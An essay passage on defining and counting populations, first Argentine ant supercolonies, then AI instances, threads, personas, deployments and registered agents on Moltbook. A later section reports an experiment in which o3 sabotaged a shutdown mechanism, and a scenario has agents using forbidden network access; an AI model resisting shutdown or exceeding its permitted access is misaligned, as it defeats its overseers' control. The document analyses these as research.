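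Suarez, Tsutsui and colleagues (1999), in *Behavioral and genetic differentiation between native and introduced populations*, tested how ants from different nests treat each other. They put one worker from each of two nests in a small vial, watched for five minutes, and repeated this at least five times for each pair of nests. Fights broke out in 9 of 12 pairings in Argentina, but in 1 of 15 in California and none of 7 in Chile, where people have introduced the species. Distances between nests were similar in all three places.

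The team also looked at three stretches of DNA that vary between individuals. They found 17 variants among 130 workers from Argentina and only 8 among 160 from California, all of which also occurred in Argentina. This would be expected if a small group of ants had founded the Californian population, an event geneticists call a bottleneck.

In 2000, Tsutsui and colleagues compared Argentine ants from their native range with ants from sites between San Diego and Ukiah, 100 miles north of San Francisco. *Success of Introduced Argentine Ants Tied to Reduced Genetic Variation* (McDonald 2000), the university's account of the work, reports that the native ants were twice as diverse. The researchers argued that Argentine ants recognise colony members by genetic similarity. After the bottleneck, ants from all over California were so alike that they treated each other as members of the same colony,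 and the colonies became one *supercolony*, a colony that can keep growing across any number of nests.

### What happens when colonies stop fighting

*Loss of Intraspecific Aggression in the Success of a Widespread Invasive Social Insect* (Holway, Suarez and Case, 1998) reports an earlier experiment on how fighting affects colonies. The researchers collected ants from six sites in southern California, where some nests still fought each other. Each laboratory colony began with three queens, 500 workers and about 50 eggs, larvae and pupae. They connected the colonies in pairs through a shared feeding box. Fifteen pairs combined colonies from different sites, and six of these pairs fought while nine did not. Another six pairs, the controls, combined colonies from the same site.

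Over seven ten-day periods, the researchers counted the dead ants and the ants out foraging, and timed how fast each pair removed dead fruit flies from a dish. The hostile pairs lost more workers, sent a smaller share of their workers out to forage, and collected food more slowly. Many of their workers stood guard at the tubes leading home. By the end, the peaceful pairs had more than three times as many young and about twice as many workers as the hostile pairs.

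In 10 of the 15 peaceful and control pairs, the queens of both colonies moved into one nest. A colony count would therefore fall from two to one in the pairs that did best and stay at two in the pairs that did worst. Holway and colleagues concluded that once colonies fuse, worker density is the most meaningful measure of population size.

The result also helps explain how small ants displace larger ones. Let population 1 be native ants and population 2 Argentine ants, both counted in workers. Suppose K1 is 1,000, α12 is 0.6 and α21 is 0.5, and K2 is also 1,000 while the Argentine ants fight among themselves. Both species then persist, because α12 K2 is 600 and α21 K1 is 500, both below 1,000, so each species can grow from small numbers.

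If the Argentine ants stop fighting each other, each extra worker might slow their growth only half as much as before. K2 then doubles to 2,000. α21 also doubles, to 1, because it is the harm done by a native ant divided by the harm done by another Argentine ant, which has halved. The Argentine ants can still invade, because α21 K1 is 1,000, which is less than K2. But α12 K2 is now 1,200, which exceeds K1, so the natives can no longer return and the Argentine ants replace them, even though each Argentine ant is no better at fighting natives than before.

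These values are invented, and the experiment measured numbers after about 70 days rather than carrying capacity. The laboratory study *Colony-structure variation and interspecific competitive ability in the invasive Argentine ant* provides some direct evidence for the effect on other species. Colonies of *Forelius mccooki* produced fewer offspring beside pairs of Argentine ant colonies that did not fight each other than beside pairs that did.

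Outside the laboratory, other causes are hard to rule out. Holway and colleagues think the lack of natural enemies, such as parasitic flies, probably helps the introduced ants too. The field researcher Nicole Heller found that Argentine ants were at least as dense in Argentina as overseas, which counts against a simple link between peace and density. Peaceful ants still eat the same food, so ending the fights reduces crowding but doesn't eliminate it. The difference between reducing and eliminating crowding will also matter for copies of one AI model.

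### Two supercolonies in Europe

For *Evolution of supercolonies*, Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002) collected about 5,000 workers from one nest at each of 33 sites along 6,004 kilometres of coast, from Italy to the Atlantic side of Spain. They paired single workers from every combination of sites for ten minutes. In 98 percent of 1,151 trials, the ants either fought hard or showed no hostility. The results placed 30 sites in one supercolony and three, all in eastern Spain, in a second that the team named Catalonian. Ants from the same supercolony never fought, but a worker died in 235 of the 241 trials between the two supercolonies.

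Diet and surroundings did not explain the hostility. Ants from the two supercolonies still killed each other after 18 months in the laboratory on the same food, when every worker tested had hatched there.

The European results also weakened the bottleneck explanation. At 17 variable stretches of DNA, the introduced ants had only 28 percent fewer variants than a native population, and a simulation suggested that at least 6 to 13 queens had founded the European population. Within the main supercolony, ants from genetically dissimilar sites were no more hostile to each other than ants from similar ones. Giraud and colleagues instead proposed "genetic cleansing", in which colonies with common recognition scents get into fewer fights and grow faster, so genes for rare scents disappear even if other genetic variety survives.

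Moffett (2012) says in *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant* that the same group later dropped that idea. Moffett thinks no special change is needed, since any colony in Argentina could grow just as large if its rivals disappeared. The ants in the southeastern United States are a useful comparison because they are also introduced. *The diminutive supercolony* reports frequent fighting between colonies there and 47 genetic variants, against no fighting and 23 variants in an equal number of Californian colonies. The difference fits the bottleneck explanation, but it also fits Moffett's, because several separate introductions would bring in more variants and more rival colonies.

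Supercolonies also complicate the case for treating the colony as the reproductive unit. Sterile workers usually pass on their genes by helping close relatives to breed. But a nest in a supercolony is a poor proxy for a family, because the ants mix so freely that, as Giraud and colleagues note, nestmates are effectively no more related than two ants drawn at random from the whole population.

### Is a supercolony one society?

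Moffett defines a society as a cooperative group whose members can tell each other from outsiders and reject the outsiders. Chimpanzees do this by knowing each member individually, which keeps their groups small. Ants rely on a shared scent, so two workers can belong to the same colony without having met. The Large Supercolony occupies about 1,000 kilometres of California, where it may contain a trillion ants. A worker carried from one end to the other would join the local workforce after at most a brief inspection. By Moffett's definition, the supercolony is therefore one colony. He compares its scent to the chemical markers by which a body's immune system recognises its own cells.

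The ecologist Deborah Gordon disagrees, arguing that no functional supercolony exists (as quoted by Moffett). She and her colleagues use the word "colony" only for a group of nests between which ants travel and share food. At Jasper Ridge, a reserve in northern California, they fed ants dyed food and found marked workers up to 50 metres away two weeks later. They concluded that the supercolony there consists of small, distinct clusters.

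Moffett replies that the data do not rule out some traffic between clusters, and that nobody has shown what would keep the clusters separate when their ants do not fight. The clusters also break up in the dry season, when more nest sites become usable, so wet soil may push the nests together.

Moffett's definition is useful for predicting which ants will fight, and Gordon's for predicting which ants draw on the same food. An ant in San Francisco takes no food from an ant in San Diego, so a model with one crowding term for the whole Large Supercolony would be wrong about both places, even if the supercolony is a single society. Gordon's clusters resemble the sets of connected shoots that some botanists count, and they have the same drawback, since the connections are hard to observe and keep changing.

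Even researchers who accept supercolonies disagree about how many there are. *The underdog invader*, a paper on the dark rover ant, defines a supercolony as the whole range within which workers from different nests do not attack each other. *Quantification of supercolonial traits in the yellow crazy ant* counts each geographically separate population as a separate supercolony, even if its ants would not attack those from the next population. The Large Supercolony, which also has branches in Europe, Australia, New Zealand, Hawaii and Japan, counts as one supercolony under the first definition and at least six under the second.

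Japanese researchers use the first definition in practice. When Argentine ants turned up in the inland prefecture of Nara in 2021, Hayasaka, Kato and colleagues paired them with ants from four known supercolonies to see which they would fight (*Undesirable dispersal via a river pathway of a single Argentine ant supercolony*, 2023). An outbreak that belongs to one of the four adds many workers to Japan's total but does not change the number of supercolonies.

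### Borders and battles

Southern California has five known supercolonies, which fight each other. Thomas and colleagues (2006), in *When supercolonies collide*, found 16 places where two of them met at an abrupt border. They visited nine of these places every week for six months and saw intense fighting throughout. Seethaler (2006), in *Invasive Ants Territorial When Neighbors Are Not Kin*, gives the team's estimate that the battles around one of the smaller supercolonies, at Lake Hodges north of San Diego, killed at least 15 million workers in that time.

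The supercolonies hardly ever interbreed. Thomas and colleagues measured genetic difference on a scale from 0 (two groups have the same mix of variants) to 1 (they share none), and found an average of 0.08 within supercolonies and 0.29 between them. In Europe, Jaquiéry and colleagues (2005) tested 332 ants from two supercolonies and found none of mixed descent, although some nests were less than 30 metres apart. Moffett suggests that each supercolony is virtually a separate species.

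The same insects can therefore give very different values of N.

| Counting unit | Number in California | What adds one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker | Perhaps a trillion in the Large Supercolony | A larva grows up |
| Nest | Millions | Queens and workers occupy a new site |
| Supercolony | Five known in the south | A ship or a potted plant brings in ants with a foreign scent |

Nests are the least reliable of these units, because ants merge and split their nests as the soil gets wetter or drier, so N can change without any birth or death. Workers are the best unit for predicting what will happen to native ants, because they eat the food and do the fighting.

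Supercolonies are more useful as groupings than as units to count. If the Large Supercolony overran Lake Hodges, the number of supercolonies in southern California would drop from five to four, but the victors would soon fill the empty ground and the number of workers might hardly change. A modeller can instead count workers and still give each supercolony its own equation, which would treat the deaths at Lake Hodges as competition between populations. However, the Lotka–Volterra equations hold each competition coefficient α constant, whereas Thomas, Payne-Makrisâ and Suarez report in *Contact between supercolonies elevates aggression in Argentine ants* (2007) that hostility rose when laboratory colonies could interact and fell after the researchers cut the connection. The equations also let every ant meet every other, while real battles take place along borders a few centimetres wide.

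## Instances: counting running copies

A running copy of a model is the closest thing in an AI population to a worker ant, but it has no separate body to count. To count running copies, a modeller first needs to know how companies run them.

### How one model serves many users

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a token, it passes lists of numbers through a series of layers that multiply them by the model's weights. Meta's Llama 3 70B has about 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 140 gigabytes, so an operator using 80-gigabyte chips has to spread them over several chips. A group of chips that together hold the full set of weights in memory is a *loaded copy*. A busy service keeps many loaded copies, and a load balancer sends each incoming message to one of them.

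When a user asks for a soup recipe, the chips first process the whole conversation so far, a step called pre-filling, and then produce the reply one token at a time. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, every layer computes a *key* for each token, which indicates what kind of information the token offers, and a *value*, which holds that information. At a later token, the model forms a *query*, compares it with the stored keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. The stored keys and values, called the KV cache, are the conversation's working memory.

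In Llama 3 70B, this memory takes up about 10 gigabytes for a conversation of 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 English words. The model has 80 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values, and each key or value is a list of 128 numbers. One token adds 2 × 128 × 8 × 80 numbers, or about a third of a megabyte. *SAGA* (2026), a paper on scheduling AI agents, gives 2 to 12 gigabytes for sessions of that length on models of about this size.

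Fetching weights from memory takes time, so operators process many users' conversations in a batch. The chips read a block of weights once and apply it to tokens from every conversation in the batch. Each conversation draws only on its own KV cache, so the content of one doesn't enter another.

After completing a reply, the server can keep the KV cache or clear it to free memory. The user's next message may go to a different machine, which will also need the cache. According to Beckmann and Butlin, operators usually rebuild it there by pre-filling, because storing and sending it costs more. The research organisation Rethink Priorities compares such a service to an agency of identical writers. Each time a customer sends in a line of a script, a different writer may take over, and that writer may add ten words to other customers' scripts for every word they add to this one.

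### What "one running copy" could mean

With this arrangement, "one running copy" could mean a loaded copy of the weights, a reply in progress or a whole conversation. The table gives invented figures for a service with 50 loaded copies, each working on 200 replies at once.

| What counts as one | N2 at noon | What adds one | What removes one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loaded copy | 50 | The operator loads the weights onto more chips | The operator clears those chips |
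| Reply in progress | 10,000 | A message arrives | The model produces the last token |
| Conversation | 200,000 | A user opens a new chat | Unclear, since the user can always come back |

The number of loaded copies is a poor measure of population size. If the operator bought chips with more memory and served the same users from 25 loaded copies, N2 would halve and no user would notice. A loaded copy also doesn't fit the definition of an instance, because it works on 200 streams and an instance works on only one. But that definition doesn't specify whether a stream lasts for one reply or for the whole conversation.

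### Chalmers's four candidates

Chalmers compares four candidates for what a user is talking to and chooses the memory thread. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the right candidate must do the actual processing, persist through the conversation, have coherent beliefs and desires (or something like them), really have the ones it appears to have, and be a single system.

The *model*, the mathematical function that the architecture and weights define, does badly on these tests. It is an abstract object that could exist without anyone running it. It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. A *hardware instance*, a particular set of chips running the model, does real processing but doesn't persist through a conversation that moves between machines.

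The *virtual instance*, the model at work in one conversation, can move between chips. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes Chalmers's analogy with the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers around the world jointly maintain the cart, but the shopper has one cart, and it is real enough to hold things and keep them. A virtual instance doesn't survive a change of model, though, even if the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

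Chalmers therefore prefers the *thread*. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes his definition of a thread as a series of instances in which each new instance receives the previous one's conversation history as its context. Memory connects the instances, so the thread continues even if the chips or the model change.

Beckmann and Butlin think a change of model ends a virtual instance, because the new model cannot use the old KV cache. In their example, Claude was asked to follow the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line. If a different model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive those words without the plan to end on "rabbit", and might well end the line with "habit". When the same model moves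 to another machine, pre-filling recreates the cache almost exactly, so the plan is preserved. On this view, a chat that passes from one model to another contains one thread but two virtual instances.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything persists. In a passage quoted in *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, Birch notes that ten steps of a conversation might run in ten data centres, and compares the user to a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. Each doctor reads full notes of the previous visits, but they are still different doctors. Beckmann and Butlin reply that far more than a transcript connects one token to the next. When Llama 3 70B computes what follows the 101st token, it draws on 64,000 separate channels from the tokens before it. This argument is strong for tokens within one response. It is weaker between responses on different machines, because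 the new machine starts with only the transcript and the weights, and rebuilds the rest.

Congdon divides the conversation even more finely. Some models process each token with a different selection of their weights, and an operator could in principle alternate between two models at every token and still get coherent text. Congdon argues that if threads exist, they exist at the level of single tokens. Beckmann and Butlin have an answer to the first example, because all tokens in such a model share the layers that read the KV cache, but this answer doesn't cover two alternating models.

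Counting tokens as individuals would greatly increase the births and deaths in a population model but leave the population size about the same. A stream produces one token at a time, so N2 at any instant would still be about 10,000 in the invented service. But a reply of 500 tokens would count as 500 births and 500 deaths, and each individual would live for a few hundredths of a second.

### Interleaved computation

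Shiller supposes that the computation behind one reply would be conscious if run alone, and asks how many minds there are when a GPU cluster interweaves it with the computations for many other replies. The cluster might contain many interwoven minds, or at most one. Shiller finds both positions coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them. A loaded copy with 200 replies in progress could therefore have 200 minds, one or none.

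The question hardly arises for brains, because a brain runs one mind. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, calls a system *enbrained* to the degree that particular pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of its computation and do so for that system alone. Today's leading AI systems are not enbrained. Shiller expects that robots that must react quickly may have more use for dedicated hardware than AI on servers does. A robot that ran its own model on its own chip would be as easy to count as an animal, because counting bodies, loaded copies or streams would give the same number.

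For a population model, the batch contains 200 instances, regardless of how many minds it has, because each stream has its own working memory and starts and stops independently of the others.

### Counting personas

Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas, the stable characters that a model can adopt. Examples are the familiar helpful assistant and "Aura", Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious being that some users believe they have awakened in a long chat. On the *instance-persona* view, an individual is the part of a virtual instance during which one persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant into Aura contains two individuals, one after the other. On the *model-persona* view, an individual is the set of mechanisms in a model that produces a given persona, wherever the model is running, so all of a model's Aura conversations involve the same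 individual.

Suppose a model is running a million conversations, and over a day 10,000 of them drift from the assistant persona into Aura. Counting virtual instances gives a million. Counting instance-personas also gives a million at any one time, but 1,010,000 over the day. Counting model-personas gives two.

The evidence that personas correspond to something inside a model is quite good. Lu and colleagues (2026), whose work Beckmann and Butlin describe, asked three models to play 275 roles, such as librarian, ghost and demon, and recorded their internal activity. In one model, just four directions in that activity accounted for 70 percent of the variation among the roles. Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into a persona called Aura. They edited the KV cache, the conversation's working memory, by shifting the entries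 for the model's own earlier words along the direction that separates the assistant from other roles. They then asked the model ten times who it was. The unedited model answered each time that it was a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one that it was a language model. The KV cache had evidently carried the persona through the conversation.

It is less certain whether personas have clear boundaries. The model-persona view needs distinct regions of internal activity that a model settles into and tends to stay in, since otherwise personas would blend into one another and there would be no definite number of them. Beckmann and Butlin find partial evidence for three regions: the assistant, Aura and an "evil" persona that can appear after training on narrow tasks such as writing insecure code. The view also has to treat a persona as one individual across conversations with no shared memory,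 even when its beliefs in one contradict its beliefs in another. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) raises a different doubt, that the everyday notion of an AI surely doesn't include regions of internal activity.

A more basic problem with using the model-persona count to predict displacement is that it stays at two whether the model is running a thousand conversations or a billion. Personas may work better for grouping instances. A modeller worried about the evil persona could still count instances but write a separate equation for those in which it was active. An instance that changed persona mid-conversation would then move from one population to the other without a birth or a death, so the equations would need a transfer term.

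### A pause, a fork and a hundred helpers

If the user with the soup recipe goes shopping and returns to the same thread three hours later with another question, a count of threads would include that thread throughout. But it would also include every old chat that someone might reopen, and N2 would keep rising even if nobody used the service. A count of replies in progress would be too low, because it drops by one whenever a user stops to think.

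Because the population model is about competition, it makes sense to consider the resources the paused conversation uses. Its 32,000 tokens of text take up about 130 kilobytes on a disk, while their KV cache takes up some 80,000 times as much space, in scarce chip memory. A workable rule is to count an instance while chips are computing for it or holding its cache, and to stop counting it when only the text remains. The drawback is that an operator that clears caches after a minute will report fewer instances than one that keeps them for an hour, even if their customers behave identically.

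The choice matters even more for agents, which often stop to wait for a web page to load or a program to run. *SAGA* reports measurements from a cluster of 32 GPUs serving coding agents. The agents spent 38 percent of their time rebuilding caches that the server had discarded during such waits, and tasks took six times as long as the model's total computation time. A snapshot that counted only agents doing that computation would therefore include roughly one in six of the agents working on tasks.

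A fork is simpler because it adds one instance. If a user rewrites the twentieth message and keeps both versions going, there are two instances that share the first nineteen messages. Counting them doesn't require deciding which is the original, just as counting bacteria doesn't after one divides. A server can store the shared part once and let both branches read it, in which case doubling N2 by forking less than doubles the memory needed.

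Suppose an agent working on a large report starts a hundred helpers to check its references. Each helper has its own stream and cache, so N2 rises from 1 to 101 within a second or so, then returns to 1 when the helpers finish five minutes later. These changes are nearly useless for estimating long-run growth, since extrapolating r2 from the first second would give runaway growth, while extrapolating it from the moment the helpers finish would give extinction.

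Averaging over a longer period solves this problem. A hundred helpers running for five minutes each make 500 instance-minutes, which adds 0.35 to the average N2 over a day of 1,440 minutes. A single helper checking all the references one after another would run for 500 minutes and add the same 0.35. The average depends on the instances' total running time, whether they work side by side or in turn. Someone who regards the agent and its helpers as one worker will want a larger unit, such as the deployment.

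### Estimates of how many instances could run

Chip memory sets a rough ceiling on the number of instances. Eight chips with 80 gigabytes each have 640 gigabytes in total. Llama 3 70B's weights take up 140 gigabytes, leaving 500 for working memory. If each 32,000-token conversation needs 12 gigabytes, 41 conversations fit, and if each needs 2 gigabytes, 250 fit. A fleet of a million such chips could therefore hold 125,000 loaded copies and between 5 million and 31 million instances, if every conversation were that long and the chips did nothing else. The ceiling would be higher for shorter conversations and lower for larger models.

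In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) forecasts a related number. Shiller uses "digital mind" for any AI system with enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. The term implies nothing about whether the system is conscious.

Shiller estimates the number of digital minds in two ways, one based on demand and the other on supply. For the demand estimate, Shiller lists possible uses, such as virtual friends, tutors, research workers and game characters, estimates how many customers each might attract by a given year, and adds up the results. For the supply estimate, Shiller projects the world's total AI computing power, assumes that some share will go to digital minds, and divides that share by the computing power one mind needs. In Shiller's worked example,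 the world's chips can perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations a second in 2050, and 0.1 percent of that capacity goes to digital minds. If one mind needs 10¹⁸ operations a second, there is enough for 20,000 minds.

The forecasts themselves are much higher than that example, partly because they measure computing power against Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023.

| Year | Demand, median | Demand, high | Supply, moderate | Supply, optimistic |
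| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 13.8 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 42.5 billion | 1.66 billion | 113 billion |

The moderate supply figures assume that 0.01 percent of computing power goes to digital minds, and the optimistic ones assume 0.1 percent and faster growth in chips. The high demand figures put every use at the top of its 95 percent range. For 2030, the lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of nearly 500, and Shiller calls the inputs highly speculative. Using a model with 70 billion weights as the standard, instead of one with 7 billion, would cut the supply figures to about a tenth, because the larger model needs about ten times as much computation per token.

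Shiller's figures count roles as users see them, not running copies, so a hundred virtual friends on one GPU cluster are a hundred digital minds, including the ones that nobody is talking to. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for about six of the 168 hours in a week, so a million virtual friends would mean about 36,000 instances running at an average moment. Simulated people living in a virtual world would run around the clock, so the two counts would be the same for them. Shiller adjusts for activity in a separate set of charts, which weight each kind of mind by its active hours and by how strongly it shows the five traits.

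### Why the count depends on speed

Even an exact count of running instances leaves out how fast they run. Suppose a fleet of chips produces a billion tokens a second. If each instance produces 50 tokens a second, the fleet is running 20 million instances. If each produces 100, the fleet is running only 10 million but doing the same total work.

Doubling the speed from 50 to 100 tokens a second halves the number of running instances because each one lives half as long, while the birth rate stays the same. Suppose each instance has a task that takes 3,000 tokens. The fleet completes about 333,000 tasks a second at either speed, and in a steady state the same number of new tasks arrive. At 50 tokens a second a task lasts 60 seconds, so about 20 million instances are running at once (333,000 × 60). At 100 tokens a second it lasts 30 seconds, which gives about 10 million.

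An operator can raise N2 without buying more chips by using larger batches. Each reading of the weights then serves more conversations, so the chips usually produce more tokens in total, but each user waits longer for a reply.

Faster hardware or software can hide growth altogether. Suppose the fleet's total output and the speed of each instance both double every year. After three years the fleet produces 8 billion tokens a second, at 400 tokens a second per instance, and N2 is still 20 million. A modeller who fitted a growth rate to those yearly counts would get zero, although the AI population was doing eight times as much work. An instance count therefore needs a stated speed, such as "20 million instances at 50 tokens a second", unless the modeller counts computing work instead.

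## Deployments: counting configured agents and services

An agent that answers a shop's email is one deployment whether its model produces 50 tokens a second or 400, so deployments can be counted without specifying a speed. The count also stays the same overnight, even if the agent has no instances running, because its operator keeps its instructions, tools, memory, logins and budget.

### What remains when the instances stop

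These lasting parts can be as simple as a few text files. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened on 27 January 2026. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of the network, a Moltbook agent's behaviour depends mainly on three text files that its human owner writes: SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md. They set the agent's beliefs and personality, when it posts, and how it continues from one session to the next.

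Business agents usually have more resources of their own. For example, Microsoft's Agent 365 software, which companies use to keep track of their agents, lets an agent log in with its own credentials, work with its own permissions and send email from its own mailbox.

For a model of competition, the budget matters most. Suppose a shop pays $300 a month for a bookkeeping agent and then switches to a rival that charges $200. The first agent loses its budget, and its operator starts no more instances for that shop. The deployment lost the contest rather than any particular instance, because the instances that did last month's books had already finished. Its instances all drew on one budget, much as physically connected shoots draw on the same sugar.

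One deployment can also use several models. The bookkeeping agent might read receipts with a small, cheap model and answer tax questions with a large one, and losing the contract would stop both. This arrangement is common enough that Agent 365 can show which models, tools and other agents an agent called, for agents on some platforms. Sorting AI systems by their weights would split the bookkeeping agent in two and group each half with parts of thousands of unrelated agents.

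### Counting the agents in a home network

*How to Count AIs* opens with the story of the Claude agent and its seventeen copies, set in 2030. The story is a good test of the candidate units because other companies' models also work on the home internet connection. Some of the copies consult a network analysis service based on OpenAI's GPT-7. A group of small open-source agents running Qwen-3-Mini examines the router and nearby access points, and consults MeshBoost, an AI-powered network-mapping service. Alexa, Amazon's home assistant, coordinates with the rest.

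Three months later, two FBI agents arrive. The home network has been using a defence contractor's access points, which is a crime. The logs show that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it.

| Counting unit | Number in the story | What the count includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instance | More than 20 | 18 Claudes, several Qwens, and whatever the GPT-7 service, Alexa and MeshBoost were running |
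| Deployment | 4 | The user's Claude assistant, the user's Alexa, the GPT-7 service and MeshBoost |
| Weight set | At least 4 | Claude 6.1, GPT-7, Qwen-3-Mini and the custom version of Claude that runs Alexa |
| Model family | At least 3 | Claude, GPT and Qwen |

The Qwens don't add to the deployment count if Claude started them for this one job and they ran on its account. The unidentified Claude adds one instance. It adds a deployment only if someone other than these four operators set it up, and a weight set only if its build has its own weights.

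The number of instances jumped for twenty minutes and then fell. The Qwen instances had shut down long before the FBI called, but all four deployments still existed and could be questioned. Deployments are therefore easier to follow over time than instances, although counting them doesn't measure how much computing the job took.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues divide the FBI's problem into two parts. *Thin identity* connects an AI's action to the human behind it. They compare it to the rules requiring banks to verify their customers' identities. In the story, it would mean finding out who ran the mysterious Claude.

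*Thick identity* specifies which AI agent acted, where an agent is a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues want it because owners cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. If a Walmart employee murders people, the law can punish the employee as well as the company, and Arbel and colleagues think the law will need a way to penalise AI agents too. A penalty works only if it sets back the goals of the agent being penalised.

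They explain the difficulty with imaginary twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law should treat the twins as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

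The eighteen Claudes could be like either pair. If each one aims only for the user to have a faster connection, it makes no difference which of them succeeds, and they are one thick agent. They are eighteen thick agents if each aims to be the one that helps. The weights and the deployment are the same in both cases.

Thin identity, by contrast, gives a count of people, which is a poor measure of how many AI systems there are because one person can run a single agent or a thousand.

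### Would ownership sort AIs into units?

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or *A-corp*, which identifiable humans would own and AIs would manage. They argue that AIs would sort themselves into units by running such companies, and they don't propose to settle how many agents there are by inspecting AIs' goals. An A-corp could own property, sign contracts and be sued.

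The owner gives an AI manager a private digital key, and whoever holds the key controls the A-corp's property. The manager can issue limited passes to other AIs. For example, one instance might be allowed to inspect network settings without changing them, and another to spend up to $100. A public register would let a bank check any pass in a fraction of a second and trace it to the A-corp and its owner.

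The next step in the argument is that an AI needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and cannot run at all without computing power. Arbel and colleagues compare copied weights that have no resources to DNA in a test tube. A manager therefore has a strong reason to guard the key. Suppose it is trying to book a flight to Istanbul, and a copy with a different prompt is trying to book one to Copenhagen. The manager might let the copy research taxis to the airport but not access the main account. It would share full control only with AIs it was confident had the same goals.

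Managers will sometimes misjudge this. If two AIs have rival goals and full control, each will hurry to spend the money before the other, and the A-corp will go broke. Over time, the surviving A-corps should be those whose controlling AIs work toward the same goals. A court could then treat each A-corp as one agent, and a modeller could take N2 directly from the register.

The premise about goals is weaker than the premise about resources, which is the strongest part of the argument. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt told it to allow "the machine" rather than "yourself" to be shut down. Arbel and colleagues take the results as a sign that some models care about their copies. The results could also mean that a model's apparent goals shift with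 small changes in wording. If so, a manager would have trouble predicting even what its own copies will do.

Selection among A-corps also depends on their owners. An owner can keep a badly run A-corp going by putting in more money. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner could also close an A-corp whose AIs pursue their own goals, after taking out all its assets. The survivors would then be the A-corps that please their owners. Those may well have coherent goals, since an agent that works against itself is not much use.

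Even if all the premises hold, the number of A-corps need not match the number of thick agents. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to hire AIs with quite different goals for minor jobs, so one A-corp could contain several agents. One agent could also be spread over many A-corps, but Arbel and colleagues doubt that this will happen often, because each new A-corp costs money to register and fund. They point out that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

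But they also favour limited liability, under which owners normally risk only what they have put in, and this gives operators a reason to split their money among several A-corps. Suppose an operator has $10 million and one of its agents causes $1 million of damage. A single A-corp holding all the money would pay the full million. If the operator had divided the money equally among 100 A-corps, the one at fault would have only $100,000 to lose. Courts can make owners pay when a company has too little capital, which would discourage splitting without ending it. The number of registered A-corps would therefore depend partly on the registration fee and on how strict the courts were, which are unrelated to how many AI systems are at work.

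### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Counts of registered agents are unreliable when registration is free and unchecked, as Moltbook shows. Within days of its launch, the site reported 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone. Wiz's report, *Hacking Moltbook*, says the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, and it had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

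Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who examined the database, told reporters about directing an AI agent to register a million users, according to Fortune (2026). If the count of 1.5 million included all of these users, one person's test made up two thirds of the population, and the other owners had an average of about 29 agents each.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted the agents that took at least one action. Its results and Wiz's figures together give four possible sizes for the same population.

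| What counts as one | Number | What adds one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered account | 1.5 million | Someone signs up, by hand or by script |
| Account that has ever posted or commented | 185,000 | A first post or comment |
| Account active in a given week | 124,000 at the peak | Any post or comment that week |
| Human owner | 17,000 | A new person claims an agent |

Whether a modeller counts registered or active agents affects the growth rate even more than the population size. After Moltbook's launch, weekly activity fell to less than a tenth of its peak. Registrations kept rising, and a screenshot of the homepage in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows more than 2.8 million agents. A modeller who fitted r2 to registrations would conclude that the population had nearly doubled, even though most of its active members had become inactive.

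Activity does not prove that an account is a separate deployment. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 agents in the site's first two months but could not determine which ran by themselves and which had a person directing or impersonating them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that 31 percent of 22,020 early agents belonged to groups of three or more accounts with the same basic name. The largest group had 167 accounts named after "coalition_node". If one operator ran them all from the same instructions and budget, they were one deployment.

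The number of owners is doubtful too. *The Moltbook Illusion* identified 18,651 X accounts that owned agents, but 31 percent of them had no followers, which suggests that people created many of the accounts just to own agents. Some people probably had several accounts.

On Moltbook, an owner has to claim each agent through an X account, but that link can break. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) describes an attempt to contact the owners of 1,494 agents that had been active for at least four weeks. Of the X accounts, 213 had been suspended, renamed or deleted. Only 58 agents had a usable email address, and for 256 there was no way to reach anyone.

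### Fifty million business agents

Companies have better reasons than Moltbook's users to keep accurate records, but their totals also depend on definitions. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May. This total is cumulative, so it includes any agents that organisations have since abandoned.

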